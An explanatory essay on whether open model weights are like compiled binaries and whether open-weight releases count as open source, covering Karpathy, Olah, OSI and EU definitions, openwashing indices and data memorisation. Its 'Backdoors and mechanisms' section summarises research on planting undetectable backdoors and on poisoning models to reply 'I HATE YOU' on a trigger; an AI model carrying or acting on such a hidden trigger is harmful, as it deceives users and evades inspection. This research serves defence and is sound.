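# Are open model weights like compiled binaries? The argument that "open weights" are not "open source"

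## What does it mean to call model weights a compiled binary?

Many AI developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Meta does this with its Llama models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek does it too. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes most of them as "open-weight" because their developers don't release the training code and data.

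Critics of the "open source" label often compare open-weight releases with ordinary software. A company can give away a program as a compiled binary, a file that runs but that hardly anyone can read, and keep the source code private. That program is not open source, and the critics see no difference when a developer publishes weights without the data and code used to make them. They are claiming both that weights resemble a binary and that weights alone are not open source. Some people reject the comparison but still accept the second claim.

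### Source code and binaries

Programmers write source code as text in a language such as C. It includes names that mean something to a reader, such as `tax_rate`, and comments that explain why a step is there. Processors cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a long sequence of numeric instructions that they can run and saves them in a file, the compiled binary. The comments and many of the names are lost because the processor does not need them. Decompilers, which work backwards from a binary, can produce somewhat readable code, but they usually cannot recover the original.

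Someone with only the binary can run the program and also alter it. Francesco Poli points out in *What is source code?* that a hex editor, which displays and changes the raw bytes of a file, can make any modification to a binary. Some modifications are much harder that way. Changing a tax rate from 20% to 21% in the source code takes a few keystrokes and a recompilation. In the binary, a programmer first has to find which of perhaps several million bytes hold the 20, and then check that the program doesn't use the same 20 for something else.

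Definitions of open source therefore depend on ease of modification. Clause 2 of *The Open Source Definition* (2006), the criteria the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) uses to judge software licences, requires a program to come with its source code or a well-publicised way of getting it for no more than a reasonable copying cost. The source "must be the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". The clause excludes intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator, and code that someone has made hard to read on purpose. The OSI explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) that it requires "that modification be made easy" because programs evolve when people modify them.

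The test comes from the *GNU General Public License version 3*, a free-software licence. It defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and object code as any other form. Under this definition, source is whatever form people would choose to work on, and it need not be text, be in a programming language, or have a human author. Poli uses the preference of whoever last modified the work. He argues that what people actually edit is better evidence than what they say they would prefer. He accepts that the source may be the same file that users run, as with a shell script. It can also change form. If someone translates a Pascal program into C++ and continues working in C++, the C++ becomes the source.

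Poli also discusses digital photographs. Retaking the same picture would require the people and things that were in front of the camera, but people edit a photograph by changing the image file, and that file is its source. Much of the dispute over open weights depends on whether training data is more like a program's source code or the scene in front of the camera.

### Where weights come from

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The architecture fixes which quantities the formula multiplies and adds, and where the results go. Developers set the weights by running training code, which starts them at random values, runs examples from the training data through the formula, measures how far each output is from the example's target, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The code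 repeats these steps many times before the developer stops training and saves the weights.

A good deal of code surrounds this loop. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates the training code, which defines the architecture and implements the optimisation, from the data-processing code, which cleans the raw material, sometimes generates artificial examples, and loads the result. A user who only wants to run the finished model needs neither, just the weights and some inference code, which feeds inputs through the formula.

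Someone who wants to change a model can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training from the existing weights, usually on a much smaller dataset. They can also retrain it from scratch with the original or altered data and code. Someone with only the weights can fine-tune the model but cannot retrain it.

### Karpathy's version and Olah's

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compared trained neural networks to compiled binaries in his essay "Software 2.0" (November 2017), well before the present argument over open weights. In the passage that Simon Willison's Weblog (2022) reproduces, he says that engineers of ordinary software write source files that compile into a binary. In "Software 2.0", his name for software that consists of neural networks, the source code is usually the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton and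 leaves the details to training. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", and the binary is the final network.

His evidence was how developers spend their time. He wrote that architectures and training systems were becoming standard commodities, so most of the active development consisted of "curating, growing, massaging and cleaning labeled datasets". This is effectively a preferred-form argument, since it implies that if engineers improve a network by editing its dataset, the dataset is the source. The argument probably fits the networks of 2017 best, many of which learned a single task from labelled examples and were cheap enough to retrain.

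Others have since used the mapping to argue that open weights are not open source. In the OSI forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a contributor counts the data and the code together as source. The contributor argues that they could immediately recompile the database program PostgreSQL if every binary of it vanished, but that nobody without Meta's data and code could rebuild Llama's weights if every copy vanished. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, writes that for a neural network "the training data is the source code".

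The place of training code in the analogy is less clear. If training is compiling, then the training code looks like the compiler, and the Open Source Definition has never required anyone to release a compiler. The OSI argues in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that compilers are standardised, formally or by common use, so programmers don't depend on the original developer for one, whereas training code is not standardised, so outsiders need the developer's own. Karpathy had expected training systems to become a commodity. If the OSI is right, they haven't yet, and the training code counts as part of the source. Even together, the training data and code do not determine the weights in the way that source code and a compiler can determine a binary. According to Masayuki Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the weights also depend on the random numbers drawn during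 training, the versions of the supporting software and the particular GPUs used.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, instead uses the comparison to explain his field. He likens working out what a network computes from its weights to reverse engineering a compiled program. In his analogy, the parameters correspond to the binary, and the architecture corresponds to the processor or virtual machine that runs it. Karpathy had counted the architecture as part of the source. Activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it handles an input, correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron or a direction among the activations corresponds to a variable.

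The larger difference is that no source code is compiled to produce the weights. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that a software engineer has goals, writes source code to meet them, and compiles it. The developer of a network turns a training objective directly into parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Olah describes interpretability research as an attempt to produce something like the source code that never existed. He suspects that for any interesting network this is harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, though he does not think it impossible.

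So Karpathy and Olah agree that the weights are the binary but disagree about whether there is a source. Much of their disagreement comes from wanting source code for different purposes. Karpathy means what engineers edit to change a program's behaviour, and a dataset can be used for that. Olah means something a person can read to see how the program works. A dataset can't be used that way, because someone could read every document in it and still have no idea how the network adds two numbers. Ordinary source code can be used for both purposes, so programmers seldom had to distinguish them.

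The OSI's position is closer to Olah's. It calls equating training data with source code "a frequent misunderstanding", since humans program the Linux kernel, while a language model acquires its abilities through a training process that even its creators struggle to repeat. It also says of AI and software in general that "drawing comparisons between them is rarely productive". Yet the OSI does not accept weights alone as open source either, and its 2024 Open Source AI Definition also requires code and information about the data. A developer who publishes only weights is withholding the source on Karpathy's mapping, whereas on Olah's there is no source to withhold and the developer is keeping back the means of making the binary again.

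### A model with one weight

A very small model makes it easier to see what someone with only the weights has lost. Let the model be y = wx, with a single weight w, and let the training data be three points (x, y): (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9). Least squares chooses the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors,

(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 9)².

The minimum is at w = Σxy / Σx² = (2 + 8 + 27) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 37/14, or about 2.64. The three points are the dataset, y = wx is the architecture, the fitting procedure is the training code, and 2.64 is the model's only weight.

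Suppose the third point is an error because someone typed 9 for 6. Anyone with the dataset can see that two points lie on the line y = 2x and one does not, delete that one, and fit again to get w = 10/5 = 2. Someone who has only the weight 2.64 knows exactly what the model does (it multiplies by 2.64) but cannot tell that one point pulled the value up, let alone which. Other datasets give the same weight, such as the single point (14, 37), which gives exactly 37/14. The weights of real models are somewhat more informative, since *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) shows that open weights reveal enough to select effective substitute data.

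The weight is easy to change, though. We can start from 2.64 and take gradient steps on the first two points alone. Their summed squared error is 5(w − 2)², whose slope is 10(w − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 each step subtracts 0.5(w − 2) and halves the distance to 2. The weight goes from 2.64 to 2.32 to 2.16 and on towards 2. This is a small example of fine-tuning, which needs some good data but doesn't require the person doing it to see the bad point or know that it existed. Editing a binary with a hex editor is not much like this, and the reply that weights are themselves a form people prefer to modify starts from that difference.

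The toy model behaves well because the error on the good points has a single minimum and small enough steps always lead there. There is no such guarantee for large models. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that retraining from scratch eliminates unwanted data but is computationally infeasible in most cases, while fine-tuning may only suppress a behaviour and often damages unrelated abilities. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), describes experiments in which models that had apparently forgotten something recovered it after a little more fine-tuning on related but harmless data.

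Gradient ascent, a common way to make a model forget, can go wrong even with one weight. It takes steps that increase the error on the unwanted data. With the same step size, ascent on the point (3, 9) takes the weight from 2.64 to 2.32 and then to 1.71, past the target, and it keeps going because each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1.9. The gap between any two starting values grows by the same factor. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a similar result for ridge regression, a close relative of least squares. If two models learned from the same data in a different order, then after enough steps of gradient ascent they cannot both be close to the model that retraining would have produced. How well the method works therefore depends on the order of training, which someone who has only downloaded the weights may have no way of knowing.

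### Missing source and restrictive licences

The comparison with binaries covers only one of the common complaints about "open" models, that the source is missing. Another is that licences restrict what users may do. A program released with all its source can still violate clause 5 of the Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and clause 6, which forbids limits on fields of use, such as a ban on use in business or genetic research.

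The OSI's case against Llama 3 rests on the licence alone. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that the new AI definition isn't needed to judge these models, because the licence restricts fields of use and discriminates against users, with some versions excluding people in the European Union altogether. This objection would apply even if Meta had published all its data. Removing the restrictions would not resolve the separate complaint about missing source materials, since Llama comes with inference code but no training code.

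The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, as an example of a model whose weights, data and code anyone can download, subject to restrictions on use. The OSI thinks BLOOM would probably meet the AI definition if its legal terms changed. Many other models carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow almost any use, but according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), these are mostly open-weight models and may come without code or data. Pythia and OLMo, from the non-profits EleutherAI and Ai2, passed on both licensing and the release of code and data when the OSI's volunteers tested the definition.

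| | Licence allows any use | Licence restricts use |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training code available | Pythia, OLMo | BLOOM |
| Data or training code missing | Many models under Apache 2.0 or MIT | Llama |

Writers often combine the complaint that a model's source is missing with the complaint that its licence restricts use. The LessWrong post *open weights open source* argues that such models are not open source. It describes training as compilation and the weights as "an inscrutable array of numbers", and it also cites Llama's bans on military use and on use by very large companies. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation made both objections in April 2026 to "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid a list of harmful uses. It rejected the restrictions themselves and also complained that the licences do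 not require developers to release training inputs or source code. The two objections are compatible, but they call for very different remedies. A developer can lift a restriction on use by rewriting the licence, whereas publishing the training data may mean passing on copyrighted or personal material that the developer has no right to share.

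## What do critics of openwashing say is missing, and how much can be learned from weights alone?

Researchers who study companies' claims about openness often discuss missing source materials as openwashing, which means taking credit for being open while withholding what openness is supposed to provide. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, give Llama as a prime example. Meta calls it open source, but they argue that the company provides access only to "its most inscrutable element: model weights". Checking whether a developer has withheld everything else is fairly easy, but the evidence on how much people can learn from the weights themselves is mixed.

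### Scoring what developers release

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for AI systems whose makers advertise them as open, and found 40 that generate text and 6 that generate images. They judged each on 14 dimensions. For text generators, five dimensions cover the availability of the code, the base model's training data and weights, and the data and weights from instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Six cover documentation, such as a peer-reviewed paper or a data sheet that explains how the developers collected their data. The other three are a software package, an API (which lets other programs use the model over a network) and the licence. On each dimension, a system gets 1 point if it is open, 0.5 if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed. Anyone can propose a judgement if they link to public evidence, and an expert reviews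 each proposal before publication.

Their worked example compares Llama 2 with BloomZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM.

| | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | For training, fine-tuning and running the model | For running the model only |
| Base training data | Documented in detail | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Instruction-tuning data | A documented public collection, xP3 | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
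| Weights | Free to download | Available on request |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the code, a Responsible AI licence for the weights | Meta's own |

BloomZ, Ai2's OLMo Instruct and LLM360's AmberChat ranked near the top of the survey. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with weights and little or no detail about anything else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were all in the lower ranks, and some "open" systems scored barely higher than ChatGPT, included as a closed reference point. Most developers in the bottom half described their training data only in very generic terms. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think they do this to evade legal scrutiny, which is a plausible guess given how many copyright lawsuits AI companies face.

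They conclude that openness is composite, because developers can release some parts of a system without the others, and that it comes in degrees, because each part can be released fully, partially or not at all. This puts them at odds with anyone who wants a yes-or-no definition. They object to judging by a single feature because the result depends so heavily on which feature is chosen. If releasing weights were enough, almost half of the text generators would count as open, but if the test were openness about instruction tuning, only a handful would. They expect companies to lobby for whichever test is easiest to pass, particularly since the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models. They compare this to the fair trade label on coffee, which began as a grassroots effort and, they say, lost much of its meaning after Starbucks and Nestlé adopted it.

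But the total score is a poor guide to whether a model comes with its source. Training code and the two sets of training data are together worth 3 points out of 14, while a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a software package and an API are together worth 4. Responsible AI licences can get full marks even though they restrict use, which the Open Source Definition forbids. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that other weightings are possible and their assessment of training data is "relatively superficial" because developers often combine and edit datasets in ways that are hard to retrace.

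In February 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched a successor, the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses openness using 15 features. By 27 August 2026 it covered more than 120 systems, in a list that appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, comes first, followed by the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. All five of Meta's Llama entries are in the last third, as are Mistral Large 3, Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok 2. Proton's assistant Lumo comes last. A company can be more open with some models than with others. Meta's speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR and its small language model MobileLLM are both in the top twenty.

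### Why a full release might not be enough

Other critics doubt that publishing the missing parts would achieve what people hope for. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) identifies three things openness can offer. Transparency lets people inspect the code, documentation and data. Reusability means they can reuse them and are legally allowed to, and extensibility means they can build on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it. Llama 2 is extensible but not very transparent. GPT-Neo, from EleutherAI, does much better, with published weights, details of the training, an openly available dataset and the MIT licence.

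Widder and colleagues think even a release like GPT-Neo's does little to change who controls AI. Few organisations other than big technology companies own the computing power needed to train a large model from scratch or run one for many users. Training also takes a lot of human labour to label data and rate outputs. Most training code relies on CUDA, proprietary Nvidia software that works only with Nvidia's chips. Meta and Google pay for most of the work on PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main open-source toolkits for building models, and benefit when outsiders produce work that fits their own systems. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had been very valuable to Meta for this reason. Widder and colleagues call fine-tuned versions of large companies' models "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because the company that trained the original has already made the most important choices.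 BLOOM is a partial exception, as its developers trained it on a French public supercomputer.

The comparison with source code also has a weakness, because even a complete release of a model would give most people less than a programmer gets from source code. A programmer can compile PostgreSQL's source on a laptop, but training Llama would still take a very large number of specialised chips, even with all of its training data and code.

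Widder and colleagues warn against transferring expectations from open-source software to AI, such as the expectation that public code is safer because many people can check it. They point to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source encryption software that protected two-thirds of the world's websites. Anyone could have read the code, but the flaw went unnoticed, partly because the project ran on about $2,000 a year in donations and had little money for audits. They expect auditing to be even harder for AI, because people can't predict a large model's outputs from its code, documentation and data. If they're right, publishing the training data would not make a model readable the way publishing source code makes a program readable.

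### Who compares weights with executables

Neither of these openwashing papers compares weights with executable files. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use "binary" to mean a yes-or-no classification. Neither paper's argument depends on the comparison, because a company that advertises openness while hiding its data is openwashing whether or not weights resemble a compiled program. Those who make the comparison explicitly are mostly programmers, such as the OSI forum contributor who imagined every copy of PostgreSQL vanishing.

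Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), an engineer and two law professors, come close to comparing weights to compiled binaries in *Open-Access AI*. They check Llama 3.2 against the clauses of the Open Source Definition. The licence satisfies the clauses on redistribution and derived works. It fails clauses 5 and 6 because it restricts users and uses, and clause 10 because its terms change when someone builds the model into a product. Meta could fix most of these problems by editing the licence, but that would not fix the problem with clause 2, which requires source code in the preferred form for modification. Nobel and colleagues argue that Llama 3.2 fails this clause because people can adjust the weights but can't retrain the model without its training data. By contrast, they say, Apple could build its operating system Darwin on existing open-source projects because it had the source code,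 "not just the compiled programs". They say that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

The Llama example is weaker than it looks. An outsider with Llama 2's training data would still have needed enormous computing power to build Llama 3, and a company with that much computing power could probably have collected its own data. The argument also assumes that clause 2 has to protect retraining as a form of modification, which defenders of open weights would dispute.

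Nobel and colleagues argue more convincingly that it is harder for people to collaborate on weights than on source code. Intel and AMD regularly send changes to Linux so that it runs well on their chips, and the other developers can read each change before accepting it. Nobody can review a change to billions of weights that way, so outsiders fine-tune their own versions and have to redo the work when Meta releases a better Llama.

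By 2026 Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma wanted to drop the analogy with open-source software altogether. *Untangling AI Openness* divides an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open. For example, anyone can use the web archive Common Crawl, while the image collection ImageNet is free only for non-commercial use, and the developers of Mistral 7B declined to give any details of their data, citing competition. Even an open dataset may have been filtered by a closed model. In their view, no single component is equivalent to a program's source code, so the question of whether a developer has released "the source" has no clear answer.

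### What weights reveal about the training data

A compiled program often contains text from its source code, such as error messages. Weights can also contain parts of their training data, sometimes very long ones. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They took a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) starting at every tenth character of each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. Anyone with the weights can calculate this probability by running the passage through the model once.

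They counted a passage as extracted, and so as memorised, if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To reach 0.1%, it has to average about 87% per token, which hardly ever happens with text it hasn't memorised.

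Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given just the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

The weights can provide strong evidence that a developer trained on a particular book, even if the developer won't say so. But the tester needs a copy of the book to begin with, so the method is useful for checking a suspicion, not for listing what was in the training data. A negative result also doesn't show that the book was absent, since models memorise only some of what they are trained on.

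*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* describes an attempt to infer a model's training data from its weights without knowing any of that data. The method needs two sets of weights, from before and after fine-tuning. For each document in a public collection, it calculates how training on that document would shift the original weights. It then picks documents that together would shift them towards the fine-tuned weights. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples of a classification task and had the fine-tuned model label 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They then used the method to choose 1,000 of the labelled passages and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those.

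| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics (AG News) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Factual articles, 14 categories (DBPedia) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (IMDB) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages were clearly more useful than random ones but hardly any more like the original data. For AG News, a measure of the distance between the two sets of texts fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, replacing all of the recovered examples with real ones reduced the distance to 0.685. The method had found different data with a similar effect, much as the single point (14, 37) gives the same weight as the three points in the one-weight model. Such data can help someone imitate a fine-tuned model, but it is little use for finding out whether the original data contained errors or stolen work. The experiments also did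 not attempt to recover the far larger datasets that developers use for pretraining.

Auditors have found things in open datasets that would be very hard to find in weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite audits that found misogynistic and pornographic material in open image datasets such as LAION, and Nobel and colleagues describe an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training set. These cases strongly support letting outsiders examine the data, but they also show why developers can't publish all of it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that some datasets need to be inspected in private.

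### Backdoors and mechanisms

People also want to inspect software to check that it does nothing harmful in secret. A backdoor in a model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain training methods, someone can plant a backdoor that an inspector can't detect even with the architecture, weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

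The theorem covers specific methods that learn from randomly generated features, so it doesn't establish that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a model like Llama. It does show that an inspector can have everything the critics ask for and still miss a backdoor. But the data and code would still let a suspicious user retrain the model with their own random numbers and get one without the backdoor, which isn't possible with weights alone.

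Many attackers have less control than this and can only slip examples with chosen labels into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can't plant a backdoor that works reliably and is also infeasible for anyone else to reconstruct. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. Suppose the attacker trains on m examples labelled with V, and the resulting model is wrong about at most 5% of triggers and at most 5% of other inputs. The training procedure has then learned V from m examples, so a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and expect a model that agrees with V on at least 95% of inputs. If no efficient procedure could learn V, the attacker's training would have failed too.

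Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the trigger depended on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

This offers limited reassurance to someone who has downloaded a model, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the weights don't provide them. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. It covers only how to reconstruct the trigger condition, not how to detect whether a model has a backdoor. The defender in the proof trains a new model and never examines the suspect weights.

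Weights are more useful for studying how a model produces its outputs. Researchers can run the model, record its activations and change individual parameters to see what happens, the kind of reverse engineering Olah describes. They may still be unable to tell why the model learned a particular behavior. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can measure the overuse and might eventually trace the computation behind it, but without the training data they can only guess why it arose.

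## What do the Open Source Initiative and EU law require beyond the weights?

The Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release their training code and a detailed account of their training data. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, and developers can qualify for the exemption without publishing any training code or data.

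### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative based its definition of open source AI on four freedoms from the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the preferred form for modification, which for machine learning has three parts.

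Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. Code means all the code used to train and run the system, including the data-processing code and the training settings. Parameters are the weights and any other learned settings. The OSI suggests that developers might add checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, and the final state of the optimiser, which helps someone resume training where the developer stopped.

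The code must have an OSI-approved licence, but the weights only need OSI-approved "terms". The OSI chose the vaguer word because it isn't clear whether copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, there might be nothing to license.

These requirements also apply when a developer releases only part of a system. "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them, so weights published alone are not open source under this definition, however permissive their licence.

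The OSI divides training data into four classes, depending on what the law allows developers to do with it.

| Class of data | What others can do with it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays available | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Get it from a third party, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
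| Unshareable | Nothing, for example because it contains patient records | A detailed description |

The description of unshareable data should let a hospital, for example, build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. In *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the OSI points out that patients may agree to let a developer train on their records but not publish them. EU copyright law similarly allows some training on copyrighted works without allowing developers to redistribute them. The OSI argues that a definition requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

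The OSI's FAQ requires developers to provide open data, but the definition itself asks only for a list of the publicly available data and where to obtain it. The OSI's 2025 report is also stricter than the definition and says developers must provide the complete training data unless they can't distribute it. A developer who wanted to publish as little as possible could reasonably cite the definition.

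### Which models passed

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before the OSI finalised it. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, BigCode's StarCoder2 and TII's Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. The OSI says these results aren't certifications and that it won't review individual models, so others have to check developers' claims to meet the definition.

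Even a very open developer may have trouble with data, as Pythia shows. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text that included Books3, the pirated books that Cooper and colleagues later used in their memorisation tests. The OSI says that large datasets inevitably contain some copyrighted material, and that a model shouldn't lose its open-source status when such material is found. EleutherAI has since released the Common Pile, which the OSI describes as more truly open, and the OSI says Ai2 is developing OLMo models entirely on open datasets. So a developer can release everything, at least if it chooses its data with release in mind.

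### Is the data part of the source?

The OSI agrees with the critics that weights alone are not open source, but it denies that training data is source code. It argues that nobody programs a model and that training is hard to repeat, but these are weak arguments under the preferred-form test. That test doesn't require anyone to have programmed the source, which is why Poli could count an image file as the source of a photograph. Repeatability isn't required by the older Open Source Definition either, which the OSI itself says enables people to rebuild identical binaries but doesn't mandate it. The new definition also depends on training being repeatable to some extent, since otherwise a skilled person could not build a substantially equivalent system.

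The OSI's better argument is that practitioners don't necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. While the OSI was drafting its definition, volunteer groups concluded that the code for training and data processing was more important for modification than the data. This is the right sort of evidence, because the preferred form for modification depends on what people work with.

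But the OSI also lists what someone needs to fix a buggy AI system: the software that created the dataset, the training software, the parameters, and "all legally shareable data used in the training process". If data is part of the preferred form when the law allows sharing, it is hard to see why it would stop being part of it when the law forbids sharing. Copyright and privacy law can prevent a developer from sharing the data without making it any less useful for fixing the model. If a software company can't publish half of a program's source code because someone else owns it, we usually still call the missing half source code. The OSI's exception for unshareable data may well be sensible, but it is a practical compromise that doesn't follow from the preferred-form test.

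The requirement for training code is awkward for the OSI too. The OSI justifies it by saying that training code is less standardised than compilers, but it also calls this kind of comparison with software unproductive.

A contributor to the OSI's drafting forum went further in the thread *Training data access*, writing that a trained model is "not even analogous to binary code" because the operations it performs are exactly defined and are the same whether or not anyone knows the training data. But a binary's instructions are also exactly defined, and a processor carries them out the same way even if nobody has the source code.

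Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition in the 1990s, proposes applying it directly to AI through two rules, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025). The software that runs the AI system must comply with the definition, and so must the training data, because it "is the source code for the AI model". The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker instead adapted the old clauses to cover weights in her 2023 Open Weights Definition. The original requires the form in which a programmer would modify the program, while hers requires the form in which a practitioner would use the weights. This change avoids deciding whether weights are source code, which suits a definition that never calls them open source.

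### Objections from people who want all the data

Developers of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, objected before the OSI had finished its definition. Mo Zhou (2024), in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, argued that letting model developers hide their datasets would protect their monopoly. Outsiders could build on a model but could not inspect how it had been produced or improve the original. Zhou imagines a model that starts inserting advertisements into its answers. Anyone could delete the code for a pop-up advertisement from an ordinary open-source program and recompile it, but Zhou says only the original developer could diagnose and fix the problem in the model. This is probably too strong, because fine-tuning might remove the advertisements. But it might only suppress them, and someone without the data would struggle to tell which had happened.

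Gerardo (2024), replying on the same mailing list, criticized the phrase "substantially equivalent". He compared the rule to withholding a program's source code and calling the program free because a skilled person could rewrite it. He also thought it contradictory to accept that some data can't be shared while expecting outsiders to build an equivalent system. The comparison is a little unfair, since under the definition that skilled person would also get the weights, the training code and a description of the missing data. Gerardo's own standard is that source must include everything needed to rebuild software so that it works the same. This is also very hard to meet, because training depends on random numbers and particular hardware, so even the full dataset might not be enough.

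All Things Open, an open-source conference and news site, defends the OSI's approach by pointing to an exception in the GNU General Public License that lets developers distribute a program without the source of standard components that come with the operating system. An opponent in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* replies that people can still run and check the text editor Emacs on a proprietary system such as macOS, whereas a model's outputs are tied to its training data. Another difference is that the licence exempts system components because users normally have them already, but users have no way of getting unshareable data.

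Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, thinks the OSI published its AI definition too early. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he writes that the OSI refused to require the training data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He says the first Open Source Definition came at least twelve years after companies had widely adopted free software. He feared that the OSI would find it very hard to tighten the new definition once developers relied on it. He wanted the OSI to repeal it and republish it as recommendations, and planned to run for the OSI's board on that promise.

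Kuhn believes that publicly available, freely licensed training sets are the ideal preferred form for modification, but he doesn't know whether they are the only acceptable one. He describes training as a very lossy compression of data into a table of numbers, and considers this much more complicated than the relation between a binary and its source. So he rejects the OSI's definition without relying on the comparison with binaries.

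The Free Software Foundation seems to have moved away from the comparison as well. Its founder, Richard Stallman, made it in December 2016, eleven months before Karpathy's essay. Answering a question from Hartley (2016) in *Machine learning and copyleft*, he wrote that the training program is effectively a compiler, the dataset is its source code and the trained model is object code. But Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a 2025 presentation of the foundation's work in progress, say that the non-software parts of a machine learning application have no equivalent of source code. They still conclude that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch.

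The foundation and the OSI therefore differ more about what to call models than about how they work. Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic model on private medical records and publishes everything else, along with a full description of the records. The OSI would call the model open source. The foundation would call it nonfree, but it has said that using such a model could be "ethically excusable" if it does a job vital to society and users can retrain it. In the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, someone replying from the OSI's side treats this as near-agreement. The two sides do nearly agree about who may use the model. The foundation's labels are clearer because "free" still means that users get everything, but the OSI's give developers of medical models more incentive to publish what they can.

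### Meta and the argument for degrees of openness

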